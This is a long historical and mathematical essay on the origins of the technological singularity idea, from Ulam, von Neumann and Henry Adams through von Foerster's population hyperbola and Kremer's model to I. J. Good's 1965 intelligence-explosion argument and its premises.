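# The origins of the technological singularity argument: Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and the idea of uncontrollable technological change

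## What "singularity" means and who used the word when

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change passes beyond human prediction or control. Most writers name the creation of machines more intelligent than people as its cause, but the broadest definitions leave the cause open. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) describe an event or phase that will radically change human civilization, and they list robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology alongside artificial intelligence (AI) as technologies that may lead to it. The word had been in print in this sense since 1958, but the American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

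The earliest known use of the word in this sense is in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found modern computing and died in February 1957. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, written for the American Mathematical Society, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The recollection is one sentence long, and Ulam did not date the conversation.

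It is unclear whether "singularity" was von Neumann's word or Ulam's. Just before the singularity sentence, Ulam quoted von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science. The singularity sentence itself has no quotation marks, so the phrase may be Ulam's own. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described the draft as tentative and written in haste to meet a deadline, though he expected to have time for changes.

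"Essential singularity" is a term from the mathematics of complex functions. In any neighbourhood of such a point, however small, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it cannot be extended smoothly to the point itself. Mathematicians call such an extension analytic continuation, and a page after the phrase appears, Ulam wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". So the phrase may have meant a point where extrapolation from the past fails, rather than one where something grows to infinity, but this is a guess based on those two remarks.

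Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who did most to popularize the word before Kurzweil, quoted the sentence 35 years later in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress", not superhuman intellect. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it people would merely get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

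Von Neumann's own writing supports Vinge's reading. His article *Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955) appeared in *Fortune* magazine in June 1955. In a central passage, reprinted in the online post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, he traced the crisis to the speed of progress, its probable further acceleration, and effects that had become as large as the earth itself. He argued that societies had absorbed earlier accelerations by spreading their activities over a wider area, which was no longer possible. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. The passage does not mention thinking machines. This doesn't quite settle the matter, since von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata and could easily have discussed machines with Ulam, but nothing in Ulam's sentence suggests that he did.

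### Three claims under one name

Later writers attached the word to a good many other ideas. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings and found that most of the discussion fell into three groups. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist and himself a party to the debate, had sorted it in the same way:

- **The curve claim:** technological change accelerates along a smooth curve, so a forecaster can say roughly when a given technology will arrive.
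- **The horizon claim:** beyond some point nobody can predict the future, because minds smarter than ours will be shaping it.
- **The explosion claim:** once machines can design better machines, each improvement speeds up the next, and intelligence shoots far past the human level.

Yudkowsky observed that these claims support one another in their mild forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. If a forecaster extends today's computing trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, he claims to know something that nobody can know if the strong horizon claim is true. He also assumes that the old pace will hold, but if the explosion claim is true, the pace should jump as soon as the researchers are machines running at the speed of transistors.

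A person can hold one of the claims without the other two. Gordon Moore, the engineer whose forecast for computer chips is the usual example of the curve, thought that a singularity would probably never occur, according to Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), which draws on a 2008 article of his. He also treated the future of his own field as predictable, publishing numerical forecasts for it ten years ahead.

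The philosopher Karl Popper is a good case of the horizon claim alone. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he argued that the growth of knowledge influences the course of history, that nobody can predict scientifically what people will only discover later, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. He denied that historical trends are laws, which rules out the curve claim in its strong form, and his argument needs no intelligence explosion. (His horizon differs from Vinge's in one respect: it has no date, because it applies at every moment.)

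Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) argued for an intelligence explosion alone, without assuming that computing would keep improving on trend or that technology in general grows exponentially. They defined intelligence as how efficiently an agent reaches its goals across many domains, a definition that doesn't involve dates. They also described what goals the resulting machines would probably have, so they didn't regard the future as completely unpredictable.

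Superhuman AI could arrive without an intelligence explosion. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway self-improvement would follow. He pointed out that if each round of self-improvement adds only half as much as the round before, a system can improve itself forever and never more than double its intelligence.

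### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Much of the confusion about dates goes away with one equation. Let $A$ be the level of technology, however one measures it, and let its rate of growth depend on the level already reached:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here $k$ is a constant that sets the overall pace, and $r$ describes how strongly existing technology helps produce more. Sandberg discusses the same equation with different letters.

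With $r = 1$, twice the technology produces twice the growth, so the percentage growth rate stays constant. The solution is the exponential $A = A_0e^{kt}$, where $A_0$ is the starting level. $A$ doubles every $0.693/k$ years and is finite at every date.

With $r = 2$, doubling the level of technology quadruples its growth, so the percentage growth rate doubles. The solution is the hyperbola $A = A_0/(1 - kA_0t)$. At $t = 1/(kA_0)$, the denominator reaches zero and the formula gives infinity, which is called a finite-time singularity.

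The table starts both curves at 1 with $k = 0.1$, which means that both begin by growing at 10% a year.

| Year | $r = 1$ (exponential) | $r = 2$ (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 20 | 7.39 | no value |

The hyperbola takes 5 years to double the first time, 2.5 the second and 1.25 the third. The full series of doubling times adds up to ten years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. At year 2 the curves differ by about 2%, which is too small for a forecaster to detect in noisy historical data.

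Any value of $r$ above 1, not just 2, produces an infinity in finite time. With the same $k$ and $r = 1.1$, it comes at year 100. When $r$ is below 1, technology still grows without limit, but its doubling time keeps lengthening.

An exponential, by contrast, has no special date. Its value grows by the same factor every ten years, so the curve looks the same from 2050 as from 1950, apart from the units. The "knee" that people often point to, where the line on a chart turns upwards, is a product of the chart. The exponential in the table always passes a tenth of the chart's full height 23 years before the right-hand edge, whether the chart stops in 2000 or in 2100. Walsh adds that on a logarithmic scale the same growth is a straight line. Getting a date from an exponential therefore requires something else, usually a threshold such as the computing power of a human brain, and the date can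 be no more reliable than the threshold.

Hardly anyone expects a literal infinity. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) reserves "singularity" for an infinite change in finite time and uses "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond the human level. He thinks physics will probably prevent a singularity. Some growth theorists reject every model with $r$ above 1 because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. Sandberg considers this too hasty, and he seems right. A formula can describe growth well for a long time and then stop applying, in which case the infinity means that some other process must take over before the predicted date.

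What takes over may be a limit. The logistic curve adds a ceiling $K$ to exponential growth:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

While $A$ is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest when $A$ reaches half the ceiling, and then it slows. With $k = 0.1$, a starting value of 1 and a ceiling of 100, the logistic curve reaches 2.67 in year 10, compared with 2.72 for the exponential. In year 46, the logistic curve is at 50 and the exponential is at 99. Early data are therefore of very little use for estimating the ceiling.

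Anything that uses up resources can be expected to hit a ceiling. Sandberg notes that even if a civilisation spread through space at the speed of light, the volume it reached would grow only with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually exceeds cubic growth. It is much less clear whether knowledge has a similar ceiling.

### Moore's law

The exponential trend that singularity writers cite most often started as a remark about manufacturing costs. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, observed that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, up to the point where defects spoil too many chips. The number of components that gave the lowest cost per component was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

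Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed a factor of about 20 in the growth since 1959 to larger chips, a factor of 32 to finer lines, and the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer design of circuits and devices. He saw no reason for the first two to slow down soon, but he thought clever design was nearly exhausted, with perhaps a factor of four left. He therefore expected the pace to fall to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, and this revised version is what people now usually mean by Moore's law.

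The revision makes a large difference to long forecasts. Over twenty years, annual doubling multiplies the count by about a million, while the slower pace multiplies it by about a thousand. The law concerns components on a chip, but singularity writers often use its name for the falling cost of computation in general, which is a different quantity with its own history. Hutter, for instance, takes the law to mean that computing power doubles every year and a half.

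### From 1951 to 2005

- **1951:** Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, tells an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and should be expected to take control.
- **1954:** Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, argues in *La Technique* that technology develops by its own logic.
- **1955:** Von Neumann's essay appears in *Fortune*.
- **1958:** Ulam puts the word "singularity" into print.
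- **1960:** Heinz von Foerster, a physicist, and two colleagues fit a hyperbola to world population and get an infinity in 2026.
- **1965:** I. J. Good, a British statistician, describes an "intelligence explosion" set off by a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Moore publishes his forecast in the same year.
- **1970s:** Hans Moravec, a roboticist, begins to forecast machine intelligence from the growth of computing power.
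- **1977 and 1980:** Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* and David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* examine why societies find it hard to steer technology.
- **1983:** Vinge uses "singularity" in *Omni* magazine for what follows the creation of intelligence greater than human.
- **1985:** Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, puts self-accelerating AI research into an equation.
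- **1986:** Eric Drexler, an engineer, publishes *Engines of Creation*, on molecular machines and automated design.
- **1988:** Moravec publishes *Mind Children*.
- **1990:** Kurzweil publishes his first book on the subject, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*.
- **1993:** Vinge presents his essay at a symposium sponsored by NASA.
- **1999:** Kurzweil states his "law of accelerating returns" in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.
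- **2005:** *The Singularity Is Near* puts the singularity at 2045.

The "Kurzweil-style" argument of the 1970s and 1980s thus came mostly from people other than Kurzweil. Hutter's short history also places Ulam, Good, Solomonoff and Vinge first and describes Kurzweil as having popularized the idea. Yudkowsky and Sandberg both say Vinge coined the word "singularity", although Vinge's own 1993 essay quotes Ulam's earlier use of it.

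## Early forecasts from growth curves: Henry Adams and Heinz von Foerster

Half a century before Ulam put the word "singularity" into print, the American historian Henry Adams tried to calculate when human thought would reach its limit. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made a similar calculation for world population, with much better data, and got an infinite population in November 2026. Neither forecast involved thinking machines, but both relied on the curve claim from the previous section, that change speeds up regularly enough for a forecaster to put dates on it.

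### Adams: from coal to thought

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, Adams began by estimating that the power people got from the world's coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Part of this growth came from better engines, which got three or four times as much power from a ton of coal in 1900 as in 1840. Six doublings make a factor of 64, so by these figures the tonnage grew only 16- to 21-fold, doubling every 14 or 15 years.

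Adams checked his ten-year doubling time against steamships. In 1905 a passenger could cross the ocean on a ship with 30,000 horsepower, and halving that every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, "which was accuracy enough for his purposes" (Adams wrote about himself in the third person). But he named no ship from 1835 to compare with the result, so this check is much weaker than it looks.

A steady ten-year doubling is only exponential growth. For the growth rate itself to rise, Adams needed longer doubling times in earlier centuries, but he had no figures for them. He suggested 50 or 25 years for the eighteenth century and remarked that "the period matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". This is circular, because the acceleration is the change in doubling time. He proposed a "formula of squares" for the longer run, in which the force acting on the mind in one century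 is the square of the force in the century before. He conceded that any other formula would do as well.

From this Adams forecast that Americans alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power, and that the nineteenth century would seem as childlike to them as the fourth. He dismissed the economist John Stuart Mill's expectation that growth would settle into a stationary state, arguing that people had been waiting fifty years for it and that radium had shown the supply of energy to be inexhaustible. Ten more doublings during the twentieth century would have multiplied the power in use by about a thousand, but world energy use rose only roughly tenfold.

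Adams went further in a 1909 essay, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", which was published after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He borrowed the idea of phases from physical chemistry, where ice turns to water and water to steam, and proposed that thought passes through phases too. He first compared thought to a comet falling into the sun, but found the comet too slow, because by his reckoning the forces available to society had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900. He therefore replaced gravity with what he called the electric law of squares, under which each phase moves at the square of the previous phase's speed and lasts only the square root of the previous phase's length.

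| Phase | Length in years | Ends | Ends, if the mechanical phase runs to 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 | 1600 | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 | 1900 | 2000 |
| Electric | about 17.5 | 1917 | 2020 |
| Ethereal | about 4 | 1921 | about 2025 |

In 1921, then, thought would come "to the limit of its possibilities". The last column is his fallback, for physicists who wanted to extend the mechanical phase by a century. (He gave only its final date; the 2020 follows from his rule.)

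No electrical law relates successive periods of history in this way, and the arithmetic is also flawed because its result depends on the unit of time, which a real regularity can't do. Counted in years, the mechanical phase lasts 300 and the electric phase about 17. Counted in months, the mechanical phase lasts 3,600 and the electric phase 60, so the electric phase ends in 1905. Counted in centuries, the mechanical phase lasts 3 and the electric phase about 1.7, so the electric phase ends around 2073.

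Adams's phases also don't add up to a finite total, unlike the doubling times of a hyperbola. Repeated square roots of 300 run 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and so on towards 1, so the later phases each last about a year. He reached a limit in 1921 because he had no names for further phases.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) has a good case for placing Adams at the start of singularity thinking, but it combines two separate passages when it reports that he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025. In Adams's essay, the phrase describes the whole twentieth century, and 2025 is only the fallback date. Adams also did not say that thought must explode at that point. It might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as the change from water to vapour, or it might simply stop advancing and reach the stationary state Mill had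 described.

It is unclear how seriously Adams meant any of this. Shaddox, in *Adams's Quest for the Unity of Knowledge*, notes that critics have not been receptive to the rule of phase and that some think Adams never intended readers to take it seriously. Adams left it to physicists to find the right values and told them to try others if the first set failed, so no date could count against him.

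### Von Foerster's equation

By contrast, the paper that von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published in *Science* on 4 November 1960 included data, a stated mechanism and margins of error. The three researchers worked in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois.

They began with the usual model of animal population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and space, so growth per fly falls as the number of flies rises, and the population follows a logistic curve. The three authors argued that this model need not hold for a species that communicates. People form coalitions, and a large enough coalition behaves like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population may then make everyone safer and better fed, in which case growth per person rises with population.

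Let $N$ be the number of people. The authors assumed that the growth rate per person is $a_0N^{1/k}$, where $a_0$ and $k$ are constants that the data must supply. This gives

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0N^{1+1/k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^k}$$

Here $K$ combines the other constants, and $t_0$ is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The authors called that date "doomsday". To find the three values they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ onwards, after discarding those that seemed to be copied from one another, and fitted the curve by least squares:

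$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

Because $k$ is so close to 1, the exponent in the growth equation is about 2.01, so the curve is almost exactly the hyperbola of the previous section with $r = 2$. Its typical error was about 7% over nearly two thousand years that included the fall of Rome, the Black Death and the industrial revolution.

The margin of error on the final date was 5.5 years either way, so the data could not identify a particular day. A hundredth of a year is nearly four days, and 2026.87 could stand for Friday the 13th of November, which would be von Foerster's 115th birthday. Press coverage did not convey the joke well. Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) put the date in its headline, and TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* presented von Foerster as the latest to "cry extinction of the human race", with "earnest and scholarly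 equations". In March 1961, *Science* published an eleven-page exchange, *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961), to which von Foerster's group contributed.

The paper had a serious target, the pessimists of the time who expected population to outrun food. Von Foerster and his co-authors replied that technology had kept pace for a hundred generations and would probably do so for three more, so that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population at a chosen level, which they calculated would require cutting families to just over two children.

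Von Foerster and his coauthors were also too confident in their extrapolation. They noted that it extended the curve only 4% beyond the last observation. That is true in calendar time, but most of a hyperbola's growth comes near the end. Their formula gives about five doublings of the population between the time of Christ and 1958, and infinitely many between 1958 and 2026.

### When the curve failed

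The table compares the formula with the United Nations' 2024 estimates, both in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For early October 2026, five weeks before the predicted doomsday, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, while the actual population is about 8.3 billion. Delaying doomsday by the full 5.5 years still makes the forecast too high: with the other constants unchanged, the formula gives about 15 billion for 2020.

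For more than thirty years, though, the forecast looked too low. The mathematician Brad Willms observes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The forecast curve overtook the real population at about that time.

The problem appears much earlier in the growth rates. The formula implies average growth of 1.6% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 2.4% in the 1980s. The actual rates, from the population table in Kremer's paper discussed below, were 2.0%, 1.9% and 1.8%. Growth peaked in the decade after the paper appeared and then declined, when under the formula it should have kept rising. The boom of the 1950s and 1960s had put population so far ahead of the curve that the mismatch did not show in the total for another two decades. Judged only by total population, the model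 still seemed to be doing well in 1990.

The hyperbola had to fail fairly soon in any case. By 2002 it required world population to grow at 4% a year, a rate that very few countries have ever sustained through births alone, and by 2020 it required population to double in about three and a half years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that a feedback loop can produce infinite growth by a finite date only if the time each cycle takes shrinks towards zero. Human population growth can't meet this condition, because each cycle requires people to grow up and have children.

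That constraint would have bent the curve around the turn of the century, but a fall in births bent it first. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two now, which is close to the family size von Foerster and his coauthors wanted their peoplo-stat to enforce. Some governments used coercion, China's above all, but most of the world reached that family size without it.

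### Kremer's explanation of the hyperbola

Von Foerster's group expected population growth to speed up because people form "coalitions," but coalitions are hard to measure, and the fit tested only the shape of the curve. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) gave a more precise reason from economics. It started from the fact that an idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them.

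His simplest model has three steps. Let $A$ be the level of technology and $p$ the population, and hold the amount of land fixed. Then:

1. Income per person is $y = Ap^{\alpha-1}$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Better technology raises income, and more people on the same land lower it.
2. Population grows whenever income is above some level $\bar{y}$ and shrinks whenever it is below, as the economist Thomas Malthus had argued. Income therefore stays at $\bar{y}$, and all technical progress turns into extra people. In growth rates, $\dot{p}/p = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\dot{A}/A$, where a dot means change per year.
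3. Technology grows in proportion to the number of potential inventors: $\dot{A}/A = gp$, where $g$ is research productivity per person.

Putting the third equation into the second gives

$$\frac{\dot{p}}{p} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is von Foerster's equation with $k = 1$.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Population growth averaged less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.04% from then until AD 1, and 0.07% from AD 1 to 1600. Across 37 periods, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires.

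This is still curve-fitting, and many other things rose over the same period. Kremer's better evidence comes from places that lost contact with one another. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If more people mean more ideas, larger regions should have advanced further by 1500. Kremer found that order. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming and cities, then Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers, and finally Tasmania, whose people lacked even the boomerang and bone needles. If size made no difference, the chance of getting this order would be 1 in 24. The model is less accurate on population density. When fitted to the Old World, it gives the Americas about a sixth of the density they seem to have had.

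He also considered whether technology might drive its own growth, regardless of the number of people. To match the old population data, a doubling of technology would have to make it grow eight times faster. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth did not speed up anywhere near that much.

The model also explains the end of the hyperbola. Step 2 assumes that population catches up with technology at once, but people can only multiply so fast. As technology speeds up, population falls behind and income starts to rise. At low incomes, richer people have more surviving children, but beyond a certain income they have fewer. Population growth then declines because of prosperity, not famine or overcrowding. Kremer was writing some twenty years after the decline began, so this part of the model explains the decline rather than forecasting it. Most people were poor for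 almost the whole period von Foerster's data covered, so a curve fitted to that data carries no information about family size in rich societies.

Statistical tests were slow to detect the change. In 1993, Kremer's preferred test still found little evidence of a break in 1970, even though he had independent reasons to think one had happened.

The ancient figures deserve some caution. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces how the standard series borrow from one another. The economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for his pre-1500 estimates. DeLong (1998) built his estimates of world output on Kremer's population series, which itself rests largely on McEvedy and Jones, so agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it appears. Kremer argues that random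 errors would tend to hide the pattern, and that McEvedy and Jones seem to have pictured population as rising in steps after great inventions, an assumption that would not produce a spurious hyperbola. This seems right, but while few people doubt that growth sped up enormously over the long run, the exact shape of the curve before about 1500 is much less certain.

The hyperbola is still a reasonable model of the past. In Kremer's table, population grew about 24,000-fold between a million years ago and 1960, which roughly matches the equation. The mistake was to treat two thousand years of good fit as evidence that the link between technology and births would hold for another seventy years.

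### Speed, and the forecasters who expected a ceiling

Around 1960, speed as well as population seemed to be heading for infinity. In the 1950s, US Air Force planners plotted the top speeds of vehicles over time, from horses to trains, aircraft and rockets, and the curve implied that vehicles would reach orbital speed within a few years. The rocket engineer G. Harry Stine used such curves in "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative", a 1961 article in the magazine *Analog*. His speed curve became vertical in the early 1980s.

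The first part of the forecast was right. The fastest person alive travelled at about 1,100 kilometres an hour in 1947, when Chuck Yeager broke the sound barrier, and at about 28,000 in 1961, when Yuri Gagarin orbited the earth. That is a doubling every three years, and at the same pace people would have reached the speed of light around 2007. Instead the crew of Apollo 10 reached 39,900 kilometres an hour in 1969 and nobody has gone appreciably faster since. Airliners cruise at about the speed of the first successful jets of the late 1950s. Concorde flew passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 and stopped in 2003. (Uncrewed probes have gone much faster, but the record-holder, the Parker Solar Probe, does it by falling towards the sun.)

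This curve had a weaker causal basis than von Foerster's, because fast vehicles don't produce faster ones the way people produce more people and ideas. The line joined a series of separate inventions, each with its own limit, and it kept rising only as long as somebody found the next one and was willing to pay for it. After the moon landings, chemical rockets were near the limit of what they could usefully do for a crew, and governments lost interest in paying for more.

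Some writers of the time expected such curves to level off. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price found that science had grown exponentially for some three centuries, with a doubling time of about 15 years on several measures. At that rate, the number of scientists grows a hundredfold in a century. The general population was growing far more slowly, so scientists would before long outnumber people. Price concluded that the growth of science had to level off into a logistic curve, or S-curve, probably within a generation or two. He allowed that growth could then resume, since a field that reaches its ceiling sometimes finds new methods and starts another S-curve on top of the first.

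In "The Step to Man", a 1965 article in *Science*, the biophysicist John Platt argued more broadly that many of the major growth curves of the time, including those for the speed of travel and communication, were S-curves close to their steepest point, and that the world was passing through a single transition towards a steadier state. The article became the title essay of a book the next year. Radio signals already travelled at the speed of light, and nothing could circle the earth much faster than a satellite without leaving orbit.

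Platt was right about travel, and the population growth rate began to fall within a few years of his article. Price's forecast has been less accurate so far, since the number of scientific papers published each year was still growing by several per cent annually six decades later. His argument still has a firmer basis than most of the forecasts in this section, because scientists cannot outnumber people. That limit means the curve must bend, but the latest date by which it must do so is far off. Platt had good physical limits for some of his curves but no limit common to all of them, so the particular cases did not imply a general levelling-off. Moore's curve for computer chips, for example, kept rising for decades.

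## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1951–1970

Adams and von Foerster extrapolated from past trends, but the statistician I. J. Good reached a more dramatic forecast by reasoning about how machines are designed. People design machines by thinking, he argued, so a machine that thinks better than people will design better machines than people can, and those machines will design better ones still. Later writers usually quote this explosion claim from a single paragraph that Good published in 1965.

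Good had worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park in England during the Second World War. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, that Good was Alan Turing's chief statistician for much of the war. The two men played chess and talked about intelligent machines.

### Before 1965

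Von Neumann and Turing both came close to Good's idea. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann said that automata below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler automata, while those above it can build more complex ones, so that the process can become "explosive". Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) includes the passage. But von Neumann was discussing complexity, and Turing, in his 1951 talk, was discussing machines that learn, whereas Good described a machine that uses its intelligence to design its successor.

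Good traced his own version to 1951 as well. A note to his 1962 essay cites a page in the 1951 *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* and a report he wrote for IBM. In the IBM report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he already described the loop: once a machine is good enough, people can set it to design a better one, an "explosion" follows, and machines take over all the problems of science and technology. Good thought this could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on what the machines did, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

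The 1962 essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology that Good edited. In it, he tried to work out which part of building an intelligent machine would be hard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but human forms had existed for only about a million of them, so Good inferred that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times as much, and one with the baby Newton's intelligence only a small percentage more than that. People would educate the machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By 1965 Good thought the main difficulty was to reach the intelligence of an ape.

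Good expected an "explosive development in science" at this point, with progress far faster than any science had ever made. He predicted major advances in medicine every month. He thought the end of disease would cause overpopulation and efficient robots would cause unemployment, but he counted on the machines to suggest remedies for the problems they created.

Good also wanted there to be only one such machine eventually, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he thought the machines would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and "presumably" decide to join together. This assumes that machines built by rival governments would have the same goals, or at least prefer a merger to a contest, and Good gave no reason why they should. He was more convincing about communication. Human committees have to communicate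 through speech, which is slow, while machines could exchange information so quickly that whether they counted as one or several would be a matter of definition.

Good's guess for all this, "for what it is worth", was 1978. He based his cost estimate on a count of the neurons in the human cortex but did not explain the date. He also accepted that machine intelligence might have a limit. In that case machines would still be wonderful at retrieving information and would translate languages and write uninspired poetry, but any explosion in science would have to come from specially bred human geniuses. He considered it "odds on" that there was no such limit.

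An editor added a sceptical note in brackets at the end of the essay, arguing that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to make progress, and that in some fields people might have experiences that nobody could translate into machine language. The editor's main example, psychical research, looks weak today. But the general point that progress depends on the difficulty of the problem as well as the ability of whoever works on it is still one of the better objections to Good.

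### The 1965 paper

Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He had drafted the paper two years earlier from talks given in 1962 and 1963. He did not name the danger that the machine would save people from. Barrat suggests the nuclear arms race, among other things, which is plausible given that the first talk dates from October 1962.

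The intelligence explosion takes up only one paragraph of the paper. About forty of its fifty pages are a theory of how the brain stores meaning and retrieves memories, which Good thought people would need to build the machine. He adapted it from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that the brain represents a word or idea by a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that are active together for roughly half a second. Good added smaller groups, which he called subassemblies. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies remain active for perhaps ten seconds and help to set off the next assembly. In his theory, two ideas are associated if they share subassemblies, and the meaning of a sentence is physically the set of subassemblies it leaves active.

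Good argued that meaning exists to save storage. If each proposition can be expressed in 100 different ways, a brain that stored sentences would need 10,000 links (100 times 100) to connect two propositions, while a brain that stored meanings would need one. An intelligent machine would have to save storage in the same way, so he expected it to handle ordinary language well. He also expected it to be a very large artificial neural network, working in parallel and learning by reward and punishment much as a child does. Apart from his proposal to connect the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters, that part of the forecast holds up well, since the leading AI systems of the 2020s are very large neural networks trained on language.

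Good measured the machine's value against that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose worth to the world someone had put at £100 billion or more. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, but added that "the sign is uncertain". Simulating a whole brain might cost $100 billion at ten dollars a neuron, but he doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million. On these figures, spending a millikeynes pays off even if the chance of success is only one in a billion. This holds only if the sign is positive. If the machine could do as much harm as good, the cost of building it hardly matters compared with which outcome is more likely.

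He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, as did his forecast for 1978. Neither failure counts against his argument for an intelligence explosion, which concerns what would follow once such a machine existed. But the failures do suggest that Good had no reliable way to judge how far off the machine was.

### The premises

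Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument from there to the explosion needs three premises:

1. Designing machines is one intellectual activity among others, so an ultraintelligent machine does it better than any person.
2. A better designer can design a still better designer.
3. The gains do not shrink from one round to the next.

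Good stated the first premise and implied the second when he wrote that the machine could design "even better machines". The third is missing. In its place he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. (The philosopher David Chalmers, who credits Good with the basic argument in *The Singularity*, later reconstructed it with more care.)

Good's premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity is true of the design but not of everything needed to turn a design into a machine. Good wrote that finding the right design would take "speculation, theory, and experiment", and experiments need equipment and time. Suppose that thinking takes up three quarters of the time people need to produce a new machine, and building and testing take up the rest. A machine that thought infinitely fast could then produce its successor only four times as fast as people could.

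How much this matters depends on what the machine is improving. Good's machines improved by getting larger and adding new equipment, so each round of improvement would involve factories. A program that rewrites its own code avoids most of that delay but still has to test the result. Better thinking could also reduce the number of experiments needed, so the limit of four is too strict if it applies to experiments that a cleverer designer would skip.

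The definition also compares the machine with one person at a time, but large organisations design computers. A machine somewhat cleverer than the cleverest engineer might therefore add little to a company that already employs thousands of engineers. Good's requirement that the machine "far surpass" any individual weakens this objection, and his 1962 point about communication weakens it further. A thousand copies of such a machine, sharing what they know almost instantly, would probably outperform a thousand engineers by a wider margin than one copy would outperform one engineer.

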